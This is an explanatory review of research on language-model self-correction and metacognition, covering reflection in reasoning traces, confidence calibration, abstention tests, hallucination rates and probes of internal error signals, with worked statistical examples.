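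This experiment gave the models little chance to learn correction. Every training trace led to the right answer, even when Kang and colleagues had cut it at its first answer, so the extra reflections mostly confirmed right answers. To address this, they ran a follow-up experiment with about 6,000 problems. For each problem, they collected one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that contained no correction, then varied the share of problems represented by the corrected trace from 0 to 100%. The chance that a trained model followed a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5.0 and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6 and 4.6% for Qwen, with no clear trend.

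That result is hard to reconcile with Tsui's finding that training on a few thousand examples of error correction removed most of a model's blind spot for its own errors. The difficulty of the errors may explain the difference. A model can learn to recheck its own work for mistakes that it would have recognised in someone else's. But in competition mathematics, a model makes many mistakes that it wouldn't recognise in anyone's work, and more examples of people or models saying "wait" won't teach it the mathematics it lacks.

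Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to the longer traces. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1.

### A second try after failure

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which may make correction look easier than it is in ordinary work. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a more open task, in which eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote new items in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. A valid item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy a published item. In each of 64 sessions, a model wrote four items, was told which had failed, wrote an explanation and some advice for itself, and tried again.

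The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but the original type of failure recurred in 97 of 120 cases. In one session, o4-mini submitted the lily-pad puzzle with the justification that it was "not part of CRT tests", although it is one of the three original CRT items. On its second attempt, the model submitted the puzzle again with the same justification.

Much of the rise could have come from simply having another go. If every attempt had a 23% chance of success and the models learned nothing from failure, the expected share after one retry would be

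0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.41

or 41%, close to the 44% observed. The scoring also made a fall impossible, because the models retried only the items that had failed. Weatherhead and colleagues included a plain retry without any advice, and it did about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. Writing an explanation helped somewhat more.

In one version of the task, models had to invent items, and 28% were valid in the end, compared with the 31% expected from blind retrying. In the other, they had to find existing trick questions outside the test, and 60% were valid, compared with an expected 49%. Reflection may therefore have helped models find items but not invent them. The expected figures are probably a little too high because they assume that a failed item is no harder to replace than any other.

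Much of this repetition would be expected by chance. Most failures in the study were of a few types, chiefly copying or lightly altering known items, so two unrelated failures would often match. When Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the types at random, failures matched 74.7% of the time. Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% repeated the same type of failure as the first. The models therefore repeated their own mistakes about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

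Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any of them rejected it. Their agreement with people was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two people who labelled the items agreed with each other about equally well (0.55) before discussing their differences, so the categories themselves seem hard to apply. Eight sessions per model are also too few to conclude much about any particular model. The study does provide decent evidence that a fluent explanation of a failure doesn't reliably prevent the next one.

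Models can correct many more of their errors when given a more specific prompt. Chen and colleagues took 62 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut them just after that answer. They then prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what else it could have done and change its strategy, and they included examples. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. They evidently knew enough to solve those 43 problems but hadn't used that knowledge in their ordinary checks.

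But Chen and colleagues selected the 62 traces because they knew the answers were wrong. Asking the model what caused an error also reveals that there is one. The model might have abandoned some right answers if given the same prompt, and it might have fixed some of the wrong ones by trying again without it. A user who doesn't know the answer wouldn't know when to use the prompt, so the result shows only that the model can repair errors that someone else has detected.

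Models don't always correct an error, even when directly warned about it. *FoE* (2026) inserted messages into reasoning traces to signal an early error. In models' first solutions, 67.1% of responses truly corrected the error and 32.4% only appeared to. In later solutions to the same problem, false corrections and refusals outnumbered true corrections. This fits Han and colleagues' worry that an early mistake can spread through a model's later steps.

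### Planting an error

Planting an error makes recovery easier to measure, because the researcher knows where the error is. The San Francisco company Essential AI used this method to look for reflection in models partway through their initial training on text. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company tested 40 versions of OLMo-2 with questions on mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, each followed by faulty reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The faulty text ended with "Wait," and the model continued from there.

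At least one recovery occurred in 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and question set. This is weak evidence, because a single recovery was enough and the largest set had more than 9,000 questions. Recoveries also became more common as training went on, which is better evidence. Accuracy correlated with the logarithm of the computing power used at .70 to .84.

Essential AI distinguished explicit reflection, in which the model's text acknowledges the mistake, from implicit reflection, in which the model gives the right answer without mentioning any mistake. By these definitions, every right answer after faulty reasoning counts as either explicit or implicit reflection.

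The second part of the definition doesn't work. Suppose the question is how many eggs are left when four boxes hold six eggs each and five eggs break, and the faulty text gives 4 × 6 as 26 and the answer as 21. A model that answers 19 may have detected the false product, or it may have solved the question again from the beginning without evaluating the faulty text. On a trivia question, it may have memorized the answer. A right answer is equally likely in all of these cases, so it can't show which one happened.

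It would help to compare these results with the model's accuracy when no reasoning is supplied. If a model gets 60% of questions right without supplied reasoning and 40% right after faulty reasoning, the faulty reasoning has lowered its accuracy, and the model may have ignored that reasoning on every question it got right. The data fit this possibility, since as training progressed, implicit recoveries increased most clearly on the trivia questions, where knowledge matters most. Some recoveries were also counted as implicit because the automatic classifier missed an explicit acknowledgement. It found only 61 to 76% of the acknowledgements that people had marked, although it was nearly always right when it reported one.

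Explicit recoveries are better evidence, and Essential AI tested what "Wait," contributes to them. It compared that ending with no added words and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed a simple mixture:

accuracy = e × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy of unprompted implicit recovery)

Here e is the share of responses in which the model acknowledged the mistake. For example, if e is 40% and the two accuracies are 70% and 20%, the mixture is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. When a model acknowledged the mistake on its own, it did about as well as when the researchers told it there was one. Failing to acknowledge the mistake seems to have been the main obstacle for these models.

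However, all of the supplied reasoning was faulty. A model that answered every "Wait," with "I made a mistake" would have done well here, but it would also have reported mistakes in correct work. Kou and colleagues avoided this problem by including copies without errors. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 47.1% of planted errors and 19.9% of correct steps, a ratio of 2.4. After reinforcement learning, the ratio was 2.9. The training made the word more common in both cases and slightly better evidence of an error. Rereading alone could still explain the link between the word and errors.

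The models did worse at correcting their own mistakes. Essential AI gave them back their own wrong answers, and they corrected at least one in 154 of the 240 combinations. The questions were hard by design, because Essential AI kept only those that every version of a given size had failed. With more training, the models acknowledged errors much more often, but their accuracy improved less consistently. Essential AI suggests that they may have learned to notice mistakes before they could fix them. They may instead have learned to say they were wrong without noticing a mistake, since every answer they were shown in this test was wrong.

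### Traces without "wait"

If words of doubt help models correct errors, removing them should lower accuracy. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from using a set of words that included "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe". The table shows the results on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for three models trained with reinforcement learning.

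| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words blocked | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

Each model attempted every problem five times, so these changes amount to two to five attempts out of 150, which could easily be chance. Shorter traces also had an advantage unrelated to better reasoning, because any trace that reached the length limit before finishing counted as wrong.

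Smaller Qwen3 models, which were trained on the traces of larger ones, lost more than 12 points on the same problems. Wang and colleagues think these models depend on the words to structure their reasoning. The scores may also have dropped simply because it is hard to write any argument without "but" or "however".

Blocking words that express doubt did not stop the checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B still tested its solution in both original equations, but it no longer derived the same algebra five times, as it had without the block. The experiment therefore shows that some models can do without these words, but not whether they can do without the checks.

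Kang and colleagues came closer to removing the actual checks. They stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small program detected a first answer. The traces became 30% shorter, and average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9%, which means the number of wrong answers rose by a quarter. The program had learned from the same imperfect markings as before, so some of the loss may come from it stopping the model at an intermediate result.

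Training can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues taught a small mathematics model to write it by training the model on 512 reasoning traces, after which it appeared about 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, the word didn't appear once in three million tokens, while the model's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The same reward multiplied the word in OLMo-3 under a different training recipe. Whether a model writes "wait" evidently depends much more on the details of its training than on whether the word is useful.

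Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, ran the opposite experiment, making a model reflect more by altering its activations. They compared activations just before "wait" with those at similar points where no "wait" followed, then added the difference to increase reflection or subtracted it to reduce reflection. More reflection raised accuracy by up to 12%, and less reflection shortened the answers by over 32% without much loss of accuracy. So reflective text can help. But they chose the activations by whether "wait" followed, not by whether the model had made an error, and a model that writes "wait" more often also has more text in which to work out the answer, which may account for some of the gain.

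### Agents that can see the result

Agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, correct a larger share of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and ordinary computer programs. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without help. The rate was 54.8% on general computer tasks and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. Most recoveries took only a few steps. In one case, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the error one step later, and went back to the airline's page.

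After every action, though, an agent receives a screenshot or a message from the program. The flight agent's screenshot showed its text in the wrong place, whereas a model that makes a wrong assumption in a proof gets no new information. These recoveries therefore don't count as self-correction in the strict sense, which excludes outside feedback. But the agent still has to compare the screen with its goal and act on the difference, and the farm-game model failed at a very similar task.

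Newer models seem to be better at recovering from their errors. On tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 64.4%. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current agents may well recover more often.

Agents in this study also sometimes recovered from errors without visible reflection. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the researchers found no point at which the agent recognised its error, either in words or in a targeted correction. An agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for a while and then buy the right product. Counting only phrases such as "I made a mistake" would miss these recoveries and wrongly include the farm-game model's admission.

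Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time. But some types of error may be easier to recover from, so an agent that recovers from one could recover from the next without having learned anything. Researchers could test which explanation is right by deleting the first error and its repair from the agent's record before the second error occurs. If recovery then becomes less likely, the agent was using the earlier repair.

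## Measuring self-monitoring through confidence and choices

A model may detect that an answer is doubtful without being able to correct it, so counting successful corrections misses some self-monitoring. Researchers can look for doubt directly by asking the model how confident it is or by letting it decline to answer. Either way, they have to separate the model's knowledge of a subject from its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

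### Perfect calibration without self-monitoring

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, a model is well calibrated at 80% if 40 of the 50 answers it gave with 80% confidence are right. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) imagines a model that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but a programmer could get the same result by adding "90% sure" to every answer, and the stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

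Cacioli compares it with a model that says 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and gets 80% of its answers right. A user could identify every mistake. Yet this model does worse on expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The gap is 5 points for the answers at 95%, which are all right, and 60 points for the answers at 60%, which are all wrong:

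expected calibration error = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percentage points

The model that always says 90% has an error of zero.

Real models also often repeat the same few confidence ratings. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and popular misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in only 79% of those.

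### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The most common measure is the area under the Type-2 ROC curve. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", and "Type 2" means that the judgement concerns one's own answer, while a Type-1 judgement concerns the question.) Suppose a model answers five questions:

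| Confidence | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

A user who accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence gets two of the three right answers and neither of the wrong ones. Lowering the cut-off to 70% lets in one of the two wrong answers, and lowering it to 60% adds the last right answer. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every possible cut-off. Here its height is 2/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second half:

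area = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.83

The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The three right and two wrong answers form six pairs. Only the pair with the right answer at 60% and the wrong one at 70% is in the wrong order, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83 again. A model that always says 90% produces only ties and scores 0.5, the value for uninformative confidence.

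The area depends only on the order of the confidence values. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that someone who says 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one would have perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration. A user who sees a single wrong answer marked "99%" would be badly misled, so it is useful to measure both sensitivity and calibration.

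### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The area depends partly on how well the model does the task itself. To correct for this, psychologists use signal detection theory, which they developed for simple decisions between two options.

Suppose a model has to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some internal evidence, a number that tends to be higher for positive sentences, and that the model answers "positive" when the number passes a cut-off. The distance between the average evidence for positive and for negative sentences, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

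d′ = z(share of positive sentences called positive) − z(share of negative sentences called positive)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A model that labels 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones as "positive" has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer would be more confident the further the evidence lay from the cut-off. This observer's area under the curve would be about 0.66 with a d′ of 1 and about 0.80 with a d′ of 2. So one model can have a larger area than another just because the task is easier for it.

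Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers.

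The calculation assumes that there are two possible answers, that the evidence for each kind of item follows a bell curve, and, in the standard version, that both curves are equally wide. It also assumes that the confidence rating draws on the same evidence as the answer. If more information arrives after the answer but before the rating, the ratio can exceed 1. Servajean and Servajean report that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio does not depend on task performance or a general tendency to sound confident.

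They used it on tasks that do have two answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". With at least 10,000 trials per task, every M-ratio fell between 0.5 and 1, so the models' confidence was informative but didn't reflect all the available information. On the missing "the", GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, so it was clearly better at the task, but its lead in M-ratio was too small to show that it was also meaningfully better at judging its own answers.

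### A borrowed measure and a biased scorer

Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. Cacioli studied such questions by asking each of four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which produced 224,000 answers. Cacioli calculated the models' confidence from the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, rather than having the models state it. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, this average corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token.

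An earlier version of the study reported M-ratios, which divide meta-d′ by d′. Ordinary d′ can't be calculated for questions like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", because answering them doesn't involve telling two kinds of item apart. An analyst can apply the formula only by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item, and confidence as the response. d′ then measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-d′ was supposed to measure. Because both numbers come from the same table, their ratio will be close to 1 for any model. The small differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among their right or their wrong answers (rank correlation .95).

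Cacioli dropped the M-ratio for this reason. Dai and Wang also calculate d′ from confidence and correctness, so their M-ratios, which range from 0.62 to 0.92, are hard to interpret, as is their finding that a scale from 0 to 20 raises the ratios. Their areas under the curve, from 0.74 to 0.88, don't have this problem.

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that its confidence removes:

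information share = (uncertainty before seeing the confidence − uncertainty after) / uncertainty before

If half of a model's answers are right, the uncertainty about whether each answer is right is one bit, as for a coin toss. Suppose the model gives high confidence to half of its answers, and that 90% of those are right, compared with 10% of the rest. Knowing the model's confidence then reduces the uncertainty by 53%, to 0.47 bits.

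With this measure, the second version of the study found that, across all four models, the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence revealed about its mistakes. This would have been an important result because it suggests that improving a model's knowledge might damage its self-monitoring.

The result came largely from a marking error. A program compared each answer with a list of accepted answers, and it often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences. For instance, it would accept "Paris" but might reject "The capital of France is Paris". When people checked 1,200 of the answers, they found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models were wordier than others.

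Cacioli changed the program to accept any response that contained a listed answer. Mistral's accuracy on the main question set rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its information share fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest. The rank correlation between accuracy and information share weakened from −1.00 to −.80 on that set and was zero on the other. With only four models, chance alone would produce a correlation of −.80 or lower one time in six, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

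Several results held after the correction. The information share varied by a factor of two on the main set, from 0.151 for Gemma 2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but, in three of the four models, barely changed how informative the confidence was.

Confidence also remained useful for deciding which answers to trust. Accepting only the more confident half of answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2. The models with the highest information shares gained the most, which is unsurprising because the information share and the accuracy gain both measure how well confidence predicts correct answers.

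Even these results are provisional. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program rejected were right, and this rate still differed between models. One sentence in the study, apparently left over from the old figures, also describes Gemma 2 as the least informative model on both question sets, but Mistral has the lowest figure on the second set in the corrected table.

An informative log-probability also doesn't show that a model monitors itself. Cacioli calls it a measure of fluency. It can be low because the model is unsure of the facts, or because there are several good ways to word the same answer. The researcher calculates it from outside the model, and the study doesn't test whether the models use it.

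### Choices instead of reports

In a wager, a model has to act on its confidence. zxsimon argues that the number a model gives when asked for its confidence may be just more learned text. Even if training has made those numbers accurate, they may not influence what the model does next. Psychologists who study animals also rely on choices.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

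p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than zero when p + pc > c, so the model should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. If a model declines more questions as the penalty rises, starting with those it would have got wrong, it must have some information about its chances of being right.

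The rule assumes that the player maximizes its average score and gives no extra weight to losses. A model that declines when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 might be less than 50% sure, or 70% sure and cautious. Researchers therefore need to vary the penalty and look at which questions a model declines as well as how many.

Servajean and Servajean tested part of this by warning the models that one of the two possible answers was high-risk. All three models shifted their decisions away from that answer. This shows control in Nelson and Narens's sense, but not necessarily monitoring. A model could avoid an answer because of the warning alone, regardless of how sure it is about the particular sentence. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the shifts occurred mainly on sentences the model was unsure about.

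Ackerman introduced two other games in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025). In the Delegate Game, the model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose accuracy it has seen. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only the questions it has a more than 60% chance of getting right. In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but it isn't shown that answer and has to answer again. To benefit from the message, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else.

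Ackerman found growing signs of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, describes the evidence as showing limited, context-dependent metacognition. The Second Chance Game has a further difficulty, because a model could pass it by solving the question again, assuming it gave the same answer before, and picking the next most plausible option. This requires the model to predict its own behaviour, but not to be aware that it had been unsure.

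Google DeepMind's 2026 contest with the data science platform Kaggle encouraged more tests of this kind. Burnell and Kelly offered two $10,000 awards in each of five tracks, including metacognition. zxsimon and a partner entered the metacognition track but won a prize for executive functions, with the set of games that included the farm described earlier. Cacioli developed one of the battery's six tasks for the same contest.

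### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Cacioli's battery has 524 items, and 20 models took all of them. Five of the tasks cover learning the meanings of invented words, judging factual claims, understanding other people, attention, and comparing quantities (for example, whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger). After each answer, the model has to keep or withdraw it, and to bet or not bet that it is right. The main measure is

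withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws all of them has a gap of zero. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even on the four tasks where it had answered every item correctly. Eight models were selective, with average gaps of at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at 39.4 points.

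Some of the averages depend on only a few mistakes. In comparing quantities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 86 of 88 items right (97.7%) and had a gap of 93.0 points. That gap is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both of its wrong answers and six of its right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its gap on the task would have been 43 points and its average about 29, moving it from first place to fourth. Cacioli gave each item to each model only once and acknowledges that the results may be partly noise.

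Cacioli also reports an "inverted leaderboard", in which the more accurate models tended to be worse at monitoring themselves. GLM-5 was the most accurate model apart from R1, which Cacioli left out of the rankings, but it ranked ninth for its withdrawal gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for its withdrawal gap. However, the battery's own statistics give a correlation of only .16 between accuracy and the average gap, so the two were nearly unrelated. Cacioli also cites the same pattern in the study of log-probabilities, but that pattern disappeared when the marking improved. This leaves little reason to think that more accurate models monitor themselves worse.

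The sixth task lets the model choose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A direct answer earns full credit if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Asking for a hint earns half credit, and declining earns a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly on 98.6% of the items, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but don't use that monitoring to regulate what they do.

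The scoring may offer a simpler explanation. A hint is worth at most half a point, so a model should answer directly whenever it is more than 50% sure. Sonnet scored 0.910 on the task and GPT-5.4 scored 0.837, so they were right on most of the items they answered directly. Asking for help more often would usually have lowered their scores. With perfect self-monitoring, Sonnet would have asked for a hint or declined on perhaps one item in eleven, so the task gave it little opportunity to show that ability.

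### Guessing in current models

The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test lets models decline to answer. Most knowledge tests do not penalize wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this encourages developers to train models to attempt every question.

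The company reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it does not answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting was 59% in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but some wrong answers may be false beliefs that a model holds with high confidence.

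A difference in either self-monitoring or caution could produce the gap between 59% and 4%. For example, a model with perfectly calibrated confidence might face 100 questions and be 90% sure on 40 of them, 60% sure on 30 and 20% sure on 30. The table shows three policies it could follow.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
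| Answer if at least 60% sure | 54 | 16 | 30 | 35% | 38 |
| Answer if at least 90% sure | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |

The model has the same information about its own answers in every row, and the hallucination rate falls from 100% to 6% only because its threshold changes. A model could even get a low rate with no self-monitoring. If it would get 60 of the 100 questions right but answered only five chosen at random, it would average three right answers and two wrong ones, for a rate of 2%.

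Some very small models have low rates, probably because they decline most questions. LFM3-1.7B, with under 2 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, an even smaller model, had the lowest rate, 1%, before the company revised the test in October 2026.

The company also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score follows the wager rule with c = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is 12% out of the 21% it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, which means it guesses almost as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can earn a high net score mostly by knowing a lot, so a high score isn't proof of good monitoring either.

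Developers have some incentive to make their models more cautious. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5% in its overall index of model intelligence. If the index uses both percentages directly, the imaginary model would gain about two points by answering only when 90% sure instead of answering everything. When the company launched the current version of the index, the top two models were one point apart.

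A better comparison would make the models answer the questions they had declined. If Gemini 4 Argon got 10% of those right, compared with 90% of the questions it had chosen to answer, it would be very good at recognising which questions it can't answer. If it got 70% right, caution would mostly explain why it had declined them.

### Could the difficulty of the question explain it?

A question about the third-largest town in Bhutan is obviously harder than one about the capital of France. A model that declines obscure questions will avoid many mistakes without any information about its own processing, and a person who had never used the model could pick out the same questions.

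This shortcut can produce impressive results. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A simple program labels every easy question "90%" and every hard one "30%", without looking at the answers. Its calibration is perfect. There are 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which form 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question, and in another 3,000 the confidence is tied:

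area = (6,300 + 3,000 / 2) / 9,600 = 0.81

The areas in Cacioli's study of log-probabilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 on the main question set. If the program withdrew every answer to a hard question, it would withdraw 70 of the 80 wrong answers and 30 of the 120 right ones. The withdrawal gap would be 62.5 points, far above the best average in the battery.

Neither of Cacioli's studies adjusts for the difficulty of individual questions, but the battery does include six items about invented words that look easier than they are because they contain a misleading option. Of the 20 models, 17 got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. They may have judged their answers by how easy the question looked, or they may have a real error signal that these items didn't trigger. Six items are too few to tell which.

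Two checks described earlier would help here. One is to ask each question many times, which holds its difficulty constant. The other is to test whether a model predicts its own mistakes better than it predicts another model's. For example, if Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawals predicted GPT-5.4's mistakes as well as they predicted Sonnet's, they would probably be judgements about the questions. Anyone could make this comparison with the battery's published data, but a convincing test would need harder questions, because Sonnet made only 25 mistakes on the 362 items in the four tasks scored by simple accuracy.

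## Internal signals of error and reports about internal states

A model that withdraws an answer may be reacting only to how hard the question looks. Researchers can look in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, for a signal of whether the answer itself is correct. They can also change that signal and see whether the doubt the model expresses changes too.

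### Reading information out of a model

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information out of activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They recorded the activations at the end of each trivia question, before the model had written anything, and then marked its answers. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and called the difference a "correctness direction". A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction:

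score = (activations − midpoint of the two averages) · direction / length of direction

Suppose each question produced only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) before right answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. The direction is then (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations of (2.5, 4) is 0.5 past the midpoint along this direction, so its score is above zero and the probe predicts a right answer.

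The direction learned from trivia also predicted which questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals the models would get right. A program that saw only the wording of the questions did slightly better on trivia but much worse on the new subjects. The activations therefore contained information about the models' chances of answering correctly that this program couldn't get from the wording.

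However, the probe did little better than chance on a set of school mathematics problems, no matter how much trivia the researchers trained it on. They suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. The same probe worked well on plain sums such as 5 plus 2, though, so the important difference may be between recalling an answer at once and working it out in steps. A probe applied just after the model reads a word problem can't detect a mistake the model hasn't made yet.

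A probe also can't show that the model uses the information, because activations can carry information that doesn't affect the output. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to alter its activations. They can add a direction to the activations (steering), copy them from one run into another (patching), or replace them with an average (ablation), which removes whatever was specific to that case.

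In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered a trivia question in a few words and then chose a confidence level, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Steering at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the confidence it stated. Steering one token later had no effect, although a probe could read the model's confidence there too.

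They also moved the activations at the line break from one question to another. Moving them from a high-confidence question to a low-confidence one made the model more confident in its answer to the second, and the reverse made it less confident. Moving them between questions of similar confidence had no such effect. If the activations had encoded only the words of the answer, the direction of the change shouldn't have depended on the model's confidence in the first answer. The line break came before the request for a confidence rating, so the model had assessed its answer before reading the request.

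### Confidence that can disagree with the answer

Neuroscientists distinguish two models of confidence. In a first-order model, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia. It gives Sydney a probability of 60% and Canberra 40%, and it always picks the more likely answer, so it picks Sydney with 60% confidence. Checking the same signal again would produce the same answer, so the language model can have low confidence in Sydney but can't reject it in favour of Canberra.

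In a second-order model, another process evaluates the finished answer using partly different information. It might rate "Sydney" as a poor fit with "capital" and assign Canberra a probability of 80%. The system can then reject the answer it has just chosen.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purely first-order system can't conclude that it was wrong. This is strictly true only if there are two possible answers. If a first-order system gives Sydney a 40% chance of being Australia's capital, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 25%, it could work out that Sydney is probably wrong, because the other two add up to 60%, but it still couldn't name a better answer.

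A first-order system could also reject an answer that the sampling program had picked by chance, such as 406 when the model gave 408 a slightly higher probability. Kumaran and his co-authors ruled this out by setting the temperature to zero, so that Gemma always wrote the most likely next token.

### Checking 7,227 trivia answers

In their experiment, Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning, and stated its confidence. Then, in a new prompt, it saw each question with its own answer and had to mark the answer correct (Y) or incorrect (N). Finally, it saw the question, the answer and its verdict, and answered again.

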